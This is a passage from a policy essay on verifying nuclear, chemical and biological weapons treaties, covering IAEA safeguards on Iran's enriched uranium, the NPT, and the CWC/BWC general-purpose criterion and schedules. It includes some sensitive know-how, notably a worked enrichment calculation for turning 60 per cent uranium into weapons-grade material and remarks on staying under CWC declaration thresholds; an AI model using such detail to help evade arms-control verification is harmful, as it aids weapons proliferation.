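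Small plants are especially hard to find. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller, who estimated that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of 90 per cent enriched uranium a year would need only about 500 square metres and less than 100 kilowatts of power. Centrifuges run under vacuum, so a leak mostly draws air in and lets very little uranium out. A secret reprocessing plant would be easier to spot, but a study at Oak Ridge National Laboratory concluded that a state could build a crude one in four to six months and have its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week after start-up.

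Governments responded to Iraq with the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it tells the agency about uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces with cloth and analyse the dust, since a few microscopic particles can reveal how highly uranium has been enriched. Miller thought this technique had greatly improved the agency's chances of catching a declared plant that secretly made highly enriched uranium. But he thought inspectors still could not verify a plant's enrichment capacity, so an operator might understate it and process undeclared uranium between visits.

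The agency also began to evaluate each country as a whole. Analysts check the declarations against inspection results, satellite images, trade records and scientific papers, looking for inconsistencies. For example, a country that imports equipment for a fuel process it has not declared will have to explain why. In states with an Additional Protocol, the agency can then conclude that all nuclear material, not only the declared part, has stayed in peaceful use. But the protocol is voluntary, and the NPT requires only the ordinary safeguards agreement.

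In Iran, the two kinds of checking gave different results at the same time. The International Crisis Group recorded that in September 2020 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that inspectors were still verifying that Iran had not diverted declared material, but were still evaluating whether there was undeclared material. They had just used their access under the protocol to take samples at one of two sites that the agency itself had named. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

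The investigation still moved slowly. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) counts more than two decades of inquiries into undeclared material and activities, with a pause from 2015 to 2018. The agency's May 2025 assessment covered four locations where Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear work or kept undeclared material. The agency found no evidence of a current secret programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. This finding offers limited reassurance, because inspectors had by then gone four years without the access that the protocol gives them. A material balance has a standard error, but nobody can calculate a similar figure for the chance that a country contains a plant unknown to inspectors.

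### Iran's unverified uranium

Iran is also the clearest case of inspectors losing track of material they had already counted. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the agency's board, estimates Iran's stock of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing the country's nuclear sites. Most of it, about 9,040 kg, was uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. The last two columns below convert the agency's weights into uranium-235 and SQs. These figures are upper limits because the agency gives only the maximum enrichment in each group.

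| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 per cent | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |
| Up to 5 per cent | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 20 per cent | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 0.5 if just below 20 per cent; 1.5 if at 20 per cent |
| Up to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60 per cent material, and the agency estimated the rest from plant records. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) cites an interview in which Grossi said that the stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs, but that this did not mean it had one. With the NRDC's lower value for an SQ, the same uranium would count as about 85 SQs.

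So the agency had a good figure for the stock, but then lost track of it. As the strikes began, Iran told the agency that it had adopted "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials and would explain them in due time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September 2025 the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran ended the agreement ten weeks later. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that June and September, but the main worry was never its fuel, which comes from Russia at 4.5 per cent enrichment.

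Grossi told the board in September 2026 that the break in continuity of knowledge had lasted more than a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*. Four Western governments, in a joint statement to the same meeting, the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), cited the agency's formal position that it could not verify that there had been no diversion. They added that no technical or safety reason now prevented inspectors from returning. Two days after Grossi spoke, 23 of the board's 35 members voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026).

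The agency's report of 13 November showed no progress on the stock, which had by then gone seventeen months without the monthly checks that such material calls for. The report also covered a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared the day before the bombing began. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the agency as not knowing the plant's exact location or "whether it contains nuclear material". Without a location, inspectors could not visit the plant. At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

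Iran answered that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It also worried that information about its programme would leak. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and legally that seems right. But Iran's fear has some basis, because an accurate declaration of where the uranium is would also help anyone who wanted to bomb it. Material accountancy depends on states being willing to make such declarations.

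None of this proves that Iran has diverted anything. The agency and Western governments believe most of the 60 per cent uranium is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, and diplomats say much of it is in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 the agency wrote to Iran about regular vehicle traffic it had seen there in satellite images, which cannot show what the vehicles were carrying.

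A renewed count may not settle the matter either. If inspectors return and find nine-tenths of the 60 per cent uranium, the missing tenth will contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than one SQ. Iran might truthfully say that the missing material is under rubble, but inspectors would have to dig for it or take Iran's word. Former officials interviewed in Furlong's *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verifying Uranium Stocks* expected the work to be a "heavy slog".

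The missing stock also makes a secret enrichment plant more dangerous. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which they calculate from the weights and enrichments of the product, the leftover uranium (tails) and the feed:

work = product × V(product) + tails × V(tails) − feed × V(feed), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the share of uranium-235. Suppose a state starts with 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and leaves tails at 20 per cent. It would get about 252 kg at 90 per cent, or nine SQs, using roughly 560 SWU. The small plant that Miller described can do 5,000 SWU a year, so in ideal conditions it would finish in about six weeks. Starting from natural uranium, the same plant would need nearly ten years. Inspectors have had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, and the IAEA cannot tell how many machines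 the country has.

### Weapons work without nuclear material

Even a complete, current count of fissile material would not show whether a government was designing a bomb. Article II of the NPT forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear explosives, but the treaty does not define "manufacture". The word could cover only the final assembly of a weapon or also include years of preparation.

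In July 1968 William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee how his government interpreted the treaty's ban on manufacture. He said that facts indicating that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a violation. Building a prototype, or components useful only in a nuclear explosive, would count as manufacture. Enriching uranium or stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme would not, if the work was under safeguards. Lawyers still call these the Foster criteria. This American reading does not bind other governments, but the treaty's members have never agreed on their own definition of manufacture.

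On Foster's reading, a country could lawfully own a tonne of highly enriched uranium, and a country with no uranium could still break the treaty. Much of the work on a bomb needs no uranium. Engineers can simulate the explosion on a computer, shape conventional explosives to squeeze a metal sphere, build detonators that fire almost simultaneously, and rehearse the detonation with a substitute metal. Some of this equipment also has ordinary uses. Oil and mining companies use precise detonators, so an inspector who finds one still has to ask what it is for.

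According to PBS News, the IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies. In its final assessment, in December 2015, the agency concluded that Iran had coordinated a range of weapons-related activities before the end of 2003 and continued some of them afterwards. It judged that these had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills, and it found no credible sign of them after 2009. The agency drew these conclusions mainly from documents, interviews, purchasing records and satellite images, and the material accounts contributed little.

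Inspectors also have weaker legal powers to check weapons design. An ordinary safeguards agreement covers nuclear material, and the Additional Protocol adds research and equipment connected with the fuel cycle, but neither sets up routine checks on bomb design. Iran's 2015 deal with six world powers went further and banned four kinds of weapons-related work by name, including computer models of nuclear explosives. It allowed some of the equipment used in such work for non-nuclear purposes, with approval and monitoring. But this part of the deal didn't provide for declarations or regular visits, and Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, acknowledged in 2017 that his tools for checking it were limited.

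There is still a good case for concentrating on material. Nobody can make a nuclear explosive without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and these are much harder to produce than detonators or computer models. The IAEA's inspection timetable already allows for the non-nuclear work being finished. The agency can therefore miss that work entirely and still raise the alarm in time if it can see the material, but in Iran it currently sees neither the material nor the non-nuclear work.

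The amount of material can also be evidence of purpose. Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT to have produced uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and the *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) argued that there was "no credible civilian justification" for so much of it. The inference is reasonable because Iran has no reactor that needs such a stock. But the stock does not establish that anyone has decided to build a bomb, because a government might accumulate the uranium to use in negotiations or to shorten the time it would need to build one later.

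International bodies can often avoid proving a state's purpose. Cochran points out that breaking a safeguards agreement is itself a violation of Article III of the NPT, whatever the state intended. When the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, it cited years of failure to cooperate over undeclared material and activities, and did not have to decide whether Iran was manufacturing a weapon.

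## The general-purpose criterion

Under the biological and chemical weapons conventions, whether an agent is banned depends on what its holder wants it for. Arms controllers call this rule the general-purpose criterion. The conventions use it because factories, hospitals and laboratories hold so many poisons and germs that an army could also use. Plutonium is scarce enough that nuclear inspectors can track the material and largely set aside a government's purpose.

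### The wording of the two treaties

The United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) quotes Article I of the BWC on its page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Members undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins whose types and quantities have "no justification" for peaceful purposes. The article also covers weapons and equipment for delivering them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

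Article II of the CWC sets out a similar test in three paragraphs. Paragraph 1(a) exempts toxic chemicals and precursors "intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", as long as their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Paragraph 2 defines a toxic chemical, and paragraph 9 lists the permitted purposes.

| Part of the test | BWC, Article I | CWC, Article II |
|---|---|---|
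| Agent | Microbes, other biological agents and toxins, whatever their origin | Any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals by acting on life processes; any precursor |
| Type | Must have a peaceful justification | Must be consistent with a permitted purpose |
| Quantity | Must have a peaceful justification | Must be consistent with a permitted purpose |
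| Permitted purposes | Preventing disease, protection, other peaceful purposes | Industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful purposes; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that don't rely on toxicity as a method of warfare; law enforcement, including domestic riot control |

The two treaties cover an almost unlimited range of agents. The BWC covers toxins whether they come from a chemist, a plant or an animal, and the CWC counts natural poisons as toxic chemicals. The CWC's definition also includes chemicals that cause temporary incapacitation, so it covers tear gas and anaesthetics. The BWC doesn't define a biological agent. Tuzmukhamedov suggests that lawyers could fill the gap from the negotiating record, including a 1970 World Health Organization report on agents that multiply inside their victims.

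Neither treaty defines "type" either, but the word still limits what a state may hold. A government that claimed to keep the nerve agent sarin as a pesticide would fail the test, because nobody uses sarin on crops. A vaccine maker can easily justify holding the strain that its vaccine protects against, but it would have more trouble justifying a strain altered to resist the vaccine.

Neither article contains a number for quantity. Ten grams of mustard gas are plausible in a laboratory that tests gas masks, and ten tonnes are not, so the amount is evidence of what the holder means to do. The IAEA's significant quantity is the same for every country, but under the general-purpose criterion the suspicious amount depends on the holder. A hundred tonnes of chlorine would be normal at a chemical works and very odd in a barracks. (The CWC does set fixed limits for some listed chemicals, but these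 are additions to the criterion and not part of it.)

An agent is illegal unless it has a permitted purpose. Zanders (2015), in *A Century of Chemical Weapons*, calls prohibition the default position and points out that the exceptions include protection against chemical weapons but not keeping them as a deterrent. This matters most for new substances. The criterion makes a new poison illegal as soon as someone makes it for war, whereas a treaty that banned only listed poisons would allow it until governments agreed to add it.

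The two tests differ slightly. Under the CWC, the holder's intention and the type and quantity of the chemical must all be acceptable. A state that sincerely meant to make dyes but held a hundred times the phosgene its dye works could use would still be in breach on a literal reading. The BWC's rule on agents mentions only justification, not intention, which makes it a more objective test. It may be harder to apply when somebody keeps a tiny sample of a common germ for an attack. The sensible reading is that the justification must be the holder's own, so a terrorist can't rely on a hospital's good reason for having the germ.

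### How a failed trade ban led to a purpose test

In 1922 the five naval powers negotiating fleet limits in Washington asked a group of experts to look at poison gas as well. The experts concluded that nobody could restrict the manufacture of any particular gas, because several war gases had large and growing peacetime uses. According to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the experts would have banned the use of gas only against cities and other large groups of civilians, leaving armies free to use it on each other. The American delegation overrode its own experts and obtained a ban on all use in war, but the treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines.

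The United States tried again in May 1925, at a League of Nations conference in Geneva on the arms trade. Its delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed that countries stop exporting gases for use in war. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) recounts that Burton warned of the need for a dividing line between war gases and industrial ones, and suggested that a military committee find it. The committee consulted chemists, physiologists and bacteriologists, who could not find one. Professor Mayer of the Collège de France replied that most of the substances were common materials, and that making medicines differed very little from making war gases. Professor Zanetti of Columbia University thought factories could switch to making war gases "almost overnight".

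The committee's rapporteur, the Italian general De Marinis, told the conference that a trade ban was impracticable in most cases and would not stop countries with their own chemical industries. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) quotes him as adding that it would leave the other countries dangerously exposed, since they couldn't import what their neighbours could make. The delegates settled for a ban on use and signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June. At Poland's insistence, the Protocol also covered germ warfare.

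A ban on use avoids the dual-use problem, because an army that releases gas at an enemy has shown what the gas was for. But under the protocol countries could still make and store as much gas as they liked, and many reserved the right to use it against an enemy that used it first. To stop preparations in peacetime, governments would have to return to the question the experts had failed to answer in 1925.

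In May 1932, a committee from fourteen countries at the League's disarmament conference reasoned that chemicals are weapons "only in virtue of the use that is made of them" (League of Nations, *Report to the General Commission*, 1932). The members defined the banned substances by their effect on living creatures rather than listing them, because they wanted to cover poisons nobody had yet discovered. They included natural poisons such as curare and snake venom. They made no exception for milder gases, partly because soldiers under attack might not know which gas they were breathing and might in good faith accuse the enemy of a breach. The Soviet delegation objected that the definition mostly restated the Geneva Protocol, and that banning preparations mattered more.

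A smaller committee considered preparations for chemical and germ warfare in November and December. The questionnaire it answered described a system much like today's, in which anyone could make, import and store chemicals and only the intention to use them in war was illegal. Mayer, who was now handling the chemical questions, and his colleagues doubted it would work. According to the League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932), they thought abnormal stocks could at most be one indication among others, not proof. A list of substances with no use except war, such as mustard gas, would soon need amending, and industry could quickly make those substances from ordinary materials. The committee concluded that, moral value aside, a ban on preparing for chemical warfare would have little practical effect. It considered preventing preparations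 for germ warfare impossible, because every bacteriological laboratory held virulent bacteria.

In March 1933 Britain nevertheless proposed a draft treaty with a purpose test. The clause, which Zanders reproduces, would have banned substances suited only to chemical warfare, except for the small amounts that laboratories needed for protective tests and medical research. Possessing substances with peaceful uses would have been illegal only "with intent to use them" in violation of the ban. The conference produced no treaty and formally ended in 1937.

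The BWC's negotiators revived the idea around 1970, and Perry Robinson records that the CWC's negotiators copied it from them. The modern criterion is an important improvement on the British draft, which would have sorted substances into those with peaceful uses and those without, and required somebody to keep the sorting up to date. The modern criterion applies the same test to mustard gas and chlorine, with different results because chlorine has large civil uses and mustard gas has almost none.

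### Chlorine, Novichok and epibatidine

German troops released about 150 tonnes of chlorine at Ypres in Belgium on 22 April 1915. A modern plant that makes 200,000 tonnes a year produces that much in under seven hours. Industry uses chlorine to make plastics and disinfect water, and uses phosgene, which killed far more soldiers, to make foams and hard plastics. No fixed quantity of either gas could separate the amount needed for a weapon from the amount industry handles on a normal day. Under the criterion, the factory can keep operating, and the gas becomes a weapon when an army takes a cylinder of it to drop on a town. OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces did this with chlorine at Saraqib and Douma in 2018. In such a case the definition is clear enough, but the quantity gives almost no warning, and the decisive evidence may come only after people have breathed the gas.

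The Novichok nerve agents tested the claim that the criterion covers secret weapons. Soviet chemists developed them in the last decades of the Cold War. In March 2018, when somebody used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in the English city of Salisbury, the CWC's schedules did not include them. It was still a chemical weapon, because whoever brought it to Salisbury had no permitted purpose for it. Member states added several Novichok agents to the schedules in November 2019. The following August, somebody poisoned Alexei Navalny with a similar nerve agent. The OPCW reported that even the new entries did not cover it, but it was still illegal.

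Navalny survived that attack but died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Five European governments later blamed his death on epibatidine, a toxin that is not on the schedules either. According to the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), national laboratories "conclusively confirmed" epibatidine in samples from Navalny. The governments thought it highly likely that the toxin had killed him, given its toxicity and his reported symptoms. They blamed the Russian state because holding him in custody gave it the means and the opportunity. The cause of death and the culprit are inferences, less certain than the laboratory result but still strong, since the toxin does not occur naturally in Russia. Russia maintains that Navalny died of natural causes, and Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny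 was killed* (2026) reports that its officials called the finding "necro-propaganda".

Chemists have made epibatidine in small amounts for years while looking for new painkillers. A gram of it could therefore be lawful in a pharmaceutical laboratory but would be very hard to justify in a prison. Neither a list of chemicals nor a weight limit would distinguish these cases.

The five governments alleged breaches of both conventions. Russia's representative to the OPCW replied that toxins belong only under the BWC, according to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*. The CWC's wording contradicts this, since its definition covers toxic chemicals regardless of origin and its schedules include saxitoxin, a natural toxin. Winning the argument would have helped Russia, because it can veto any Security Council action on a BWC complaint.

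The BWC also has a gap, because Article I doesn't explicitly ban the use of biological weapons. Members addressed this at their 1996 review conference by declaring that any use of biological agents or toxins inconsistent with peaceful purposes is effectively a violation of Article I.

### Tear gas and incapacitating drugs

Police in many countries may fire tear gas at a crowd, but Article I of the CWC forbids soldiers to use the same grenade as a method of warfare. An army therefore may not use a mild irritant on people it may lawfully shoot. The League's committee gave the best defence of this seemingly perverse rule in 1932. It accepted that police use could spare lives, but saw serious practical objections to treating some gases differently from others in war. A soldier who sees a gas cloud coming can't tell which gas it is, and his commander may respond with a more dangerous one.

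The police exception also lets an army justify owning tear gas. In December 1932 the League's committee proposed that governments report which substances and devices their police used, and in what quantities. An international commission would then check whether the quantities were out of proportion to police needs. The CWC is weaker because members have to declare which chemicals they hold for riot control, but not how much of each. The OPCW therefore cannot routinely compare stocks with needs, although quantity is part of the legal test.

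Governments also disagree about where policing ends and warfare begins. A 1975 American executive order lets US forces use riot control agents in war in some defensive situations, such as rescuing downed aircrew in remote areas. It also covers controlling rioting prisoners of war, which is close to ordinary policing. Rescuing aircrew is harder to fit within the CWC, because the people breathing the gas would probably be enemy fighters.

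Incapacitating drugs are a harder case for the law-enforcement exception. In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller, before storming the building. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the drugs. Freeing hostages is law enforcement, and paragraph 9 permits law enforcement "including" riot control, which implies that police may use other chemicals too. On that reading, Russia used the drugs for a permitted purpose.

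The test also requires the type and quantity of the chemical to fit the purpose. An anaesthetist gives one patient a measured dose and monitors their breathing. Police who fill a theatre with vapour cannot control how much each person inhales, and enough vapour to disable an armed man quickly may kill a child or someone sitting near a vent. This is a good argument that such drugs are the wrong type for this purpose, whatever the police intend.

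CWC members took nineteen years to come to a similar conclusion. In December 2021 their annual conference decided, by a vote and over Russia's opposition, that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The decision covers aerosols but not injections, and it amended neither the treaty nor the schedules. Members can evidently narrow an exception without knowing which drug somebody will try next.

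### Making an agent in order to defend against it

A country that wants gas masks, vaccines or detectors needs some poison or pathogen to test them with. In 1932 the League's committee concluded that laboratory tests of masks needed insignificant amounts of poison. Field trials needed more, but still extremely little compared with an attack. The committee thought governments could cap the weight of poison their armed forces received for such trials, but doubted that a cap would achieve much, because private firms did similar work and a government could always hire one.

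Quantity separates defence from attack fairly well for chemicals, but much less well for germs. A laboratory with one milligram of a bacterium that divides every half hour could grow a kilogram in about ten hours, given ideal conditions and a large enough tank, because a millionfold increase takes only about twenty doublings. An inspector who found only the milligram would learn little about how much the laboratory could have by the next day. The inspector would learn more from the strain, the size of the fermenters, and any equipment for drying and milling the product.

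The BWC allows agents for protective purposes, and Tuzmukhamedov reads it as leaving research into defences against banned weapons lawful, whether or not that counts as a peaceful purpose. It is harder to say how far a defender may go in imitating an attacker. In the late 1990s the Central Intelligence Agency built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, filled it with harmless material, and tested it to learn how well it would spread anthrax. American officials called the work defensive. Critics replied that Article I allows protective work with agents but not with delivery devices. Both sides have a case. The ban covers devices designed for hostile purposes, and a test model built to measure a threat arguably isn't one. But an outsider would have seen a government secretly building a germ bomb, and another country doing the same for worse reasons could have given the same explanation.

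### Arguments for and against a purpose test

Perry Robinson gives the two main arguments for the criterion: it covers secret and undiscovered agents, and it leaves industry free to use dual-use chemicals. The Novichok cases support the first argument, and the existence of a large lawful chemical industry supports the second.

Zanders goes further and suggests applying the same principle to nuclear technology. Governments would forbid all uranium enrichment except for permitted purposes, and the same rule would apply to countries with and without nuclear weapons. He thinks this would end the haggling over how many centrifuges a country may have. That seems too hopeful, because quantity is part of the criterion. Inspectors would still have to decide whether the number of centrifuges fitted the country's reactors, and diplomats would haggle over that.

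Critics of the criterion start from the fact that a purpose can't be observed. The League's committee gave the example of a government that increases its production of arsenic compounds. The government might want them for treating tropical diseases or for making poison gas, and the factory would look much the same either way. A rule about AI that depended on a developer's intent would have the same problem.

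The usual reply is that outsiders can infer a purpose from what people do. The League's committee itself accepted that others can reasonably demand an explanation if a government orders a substance with no known use except war. A secret site, a military customer or a machine for filling shells would add to the suspicion. Criminal courts routinely make such inferences. *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Crawford, Dugard, Heymann and colleagues, 1998) used the criterion to define an international crime. It would punish anyone who "knowingly" made or used such weapons, but not a person who reasonably believed the work was lawful. Acting under a superior's orders would be no defence.

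This answers the claim that purpose is unknowable, but it does less to answer the worry about timing. A prosecutor usually arrives after the event, can compel witnesses and may take years. An inspector has a few days, and the government that provides the documents may be the one under suspicion. The inference is also weakest for common industrial poisons and for germs that a laboratory can multiply in a day, and the stakes may be highest in those cases.

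Critics also object to the exceptions, because a state can describe almost any weapons work as defence, medicine or policing. Both the Soviet Union and Iraq hid biological weapons programmes. But the League's committee warned that banning protective research would give a "decisive superiority" to whoever broke the rules, because everyone else would be defenceless. Members can instead tighten the interpretation, as they did over use in 1996 and aerosols in 2021. That helps with governments that push at the edges of the law but want to stay within it, though it does little about governments that lie.

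The most damaging criticism concerns enforcement. OPCW inspectors don't routinely look for unlisted poisons, and the BWC has no inspectors. Perry Robinson explains that the CWC leaves each government to decide how to police the huge number of unlisted chemicals on its territory. This works tolerably well against a rogue company or a terrorist, but not when the government is the offender. He acknowledges the danger and argues for closer links between national and international authorities rather than a smaller national role.

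Defenders of the CWC can also point to challenge inspections, which don't depend on the lists, but no member has ever requested one. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that an inspection over Navalny's death would probably find nothing. He thought someone had made the epibatidine in an ordinary chemical laboratory and could easily have removed the traces before inspectors arrived.

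The OPCW does better at identifying a poison after an attack. It confirmed Novichok in the Skripal case in 2018 and a nerve agent of the same group in Navalny's samples in 2020, but it did not formally find Russia in violation either time. If it had, member states could have restricted Russia's rights in the organisation or referred the matter to the Security Council, where Russia could have vetoed any binding measure. After the epibatidine finding, the five governments wrote to the Director-General to report a breach, apparently without asking for an inspection.

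## Lists and quantity limits in the chemical and biological regimes

Inspectors cannot visit every factory that handles toxic chemicals and work out what its owner intends. The CWC's negotiators therefore supplemented the general-purpose criterion with three schedules of chemicals and a set of tonnage figures that determine which plants a government must declare and which of them inspectors may visit. The BWC's members tried to agree on similar lists and figures in the 1990s but failed, partly because a quantity limit means much less for agents that can multiply.

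### The three schedules

Perry Robinson counted 43 entries in the original schedules, 16 for poisons and 27 for precursors. Many entries cover a family of related molecules, so the number of individual chemicals is much larger. According to the *Handbook on Chemicals*, a web page from India's national authority (NACWC), member states declared 2,236 different scheduled chemicals between 1997 and the end of 2023.

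Under the guidelines in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, governments weigh a chemical's danger against its civil uses. Schedule 1 covers chemicals already made as weapons that have little or no peaceful use, their close chemical relatives, and precursors that turn into one of them in the last step of production. It includes sarin, mustard gas and ricin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, such as thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor that ink makers also use. Schedule 3 covers chemicals such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which have served as weapons but which industry may make in thousands of tonnes.

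The order of the schedules is therefore a poor guide to how deadly a chemical is. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War but is in the schedule with the lightest controls, and chlorine is not in any schedule.

The annex states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". They only determine what governments declare and where inspectors go, but people easily mistake them for the ban itself. NACWC's questions and answers for Indian companies describe Schedule 1 chemicals as "Chemical Weapons". This does little harm to a company filling in a form, but an official who took it literally would overlook poisons that aren't on the schedules.

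### Ceilings and thresholds

The convention limits quantities only for Schedule 1 chemicals. A member state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. Most production must take place at a single small-scale facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres and the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. One other site may make up to 10 kg a year for protective work, and research or medical sites may each make up to 10 kg a year.

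One tonne is very little for an army but a great deal for a terrorist group. Russia declared a stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes when it joined the convention, while the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a few litres of impure sarin. The ceiling makes sense as a way to stop a government from building an arsenal behind a defensive programme, and the limit on vessels means the government would first have to build or convert another plant. The ceiling does not create a right to hold a tonne, because the general-purpose criterion still applies to smaller amounts.

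For other chemicals the convention sets no maximum. It sets a yearly amount above which a site must be declared, and usually a higher one above which the site is subject to routine inspection.

| Type of chemical | Government must declare the site | Inspectors may visit routinely |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Above 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | Every declared site |
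| Schedule 2: the incapacitating agent BZ | Above 1 kg | Above 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other poisons | Above 100 kg | Above 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: precursors | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Above 30 tonnes of one chemical | Above 200 tonnes in total |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 30 tonnes of one chemical | Above 200 tonnes of one chemical |
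| Other unlisted organic chemicals | Above 200 tonnes in total | Above 200 tonnes in total |

The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to sites that make, process or use the chemical, while those for Schedule 3 and the unlisted chemicals apply only to sites that make them. Sites that produce only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. UKNA's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guidance note for British companies, still applies the original 30-tonne figure for Schedule 3 and asks for an advance declaration from any site that expects to exceed it in the coming year.

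The rules for unlisted organic chemicals are more about equipment than about the chemicals. Many of these plants make small batches of different products in vessels and pipes that workers can adapt to each new recipe, and some plants could switch to making a weapon. The threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine because nerve agents and mustard gas contain one or more of these elements, so a plant that already handles them is closer to being able to make a weapon.

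Governments intended the industrial declarations to identify sites that a cheat might find attractive as cover. Perry Robinson explains that routine visits were supposed to make those sites less useful for hiding a weapons programme and push cheats towards more exposed places. This aim is more modest than finding every weapon, and more achievable. A secret plant with no civil business is more exposed because its operators have to explain its purchases, guards and waste to anyone who notices them.

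He was less sure about using tonnage to select the sites. Senior people from the chemical industry took part throughout the negotiation that set the thresholds, and he calls the thresholds a compromise that may not cover all the plants most open to abuse. For example, a company could make 29 tonnes of phosgene at each of seven sites, 203 tonnes in total, without having to declare any of the sites. Chlorine does not have to be declared in any quantity, because it is not on the lists and the rules for unlisted chemicals cover only organic ones, which contain carbon.

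Industry also obtained limits on the inspections. Perry Robinson describes agreements between the OPCW and governments that confine inspectors to the parts of a site where workers handle a scheduled chemical. In 1998 he expected perhaps one visit every three years at a particular plant. Inspectors visit plants with unlisted chemicals much less often. Governments have declared more than 4,000 such plants that are open to inspection, and inspectors visited 130 of them in 2025. At that rate, the average plant would wait about thirty years between visits.

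Lists can also hinder lawful work. Saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 poison that accumulates in shellfish, is an ingredient in the kits that public health laboratories use to test mussels and clams. The convention required 30 days' notice before anyone sent a Schedule 1 chemical abroad, which was too long for a laboratory facing an outbreak of poisoning. In 1999 members changed the rule so that anyone sending 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes could notify the OPCW at the time of transfer.

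### Who watches the unlisted chemicals

Article VI of the CWC requires each member to make sure that people on its territory use toxic chemicals and precursors only for permitted purposes. The convention sets detailed rules for doing this with scheduled chemicals but leaves the rest to national authorities.

Perry Robinson reports that the negotiators thought there could be too much verification as well as too little, since the system has to persuade governments that they are better off inside the treaty than outside it. They expected that if companies answered first to their own government, there would be less bureaucracy, and trade secrets would face the same risk as in companies' other dealings with officials. Another reason to rely on national authorities is that the OPCW, with about 500 staff, cannot keep watch over every toxic substance in 193 countries. A national authority can draw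 on licences, customs records and the police.

Botulinum toxin is an example of what this leaves to national officials. It is one of the most poisonous substances known, and doctors inject minute amounts of it to relax muscles. It is not on the schedules, so a company that makes it has no Schedule 1 ceiling to observe. When Perry Robinson wrote, the company had to declare its plant as a maker of unlisted organic chemicals only if the national authority thought that bacteria "produce by synthesis" as chemists do. Members also disagreed about how dilute a scheduled chemical could be in a mixture before it stopped counting. Each authority settled such points for itself, so identical factories in different countries might have had different duties.

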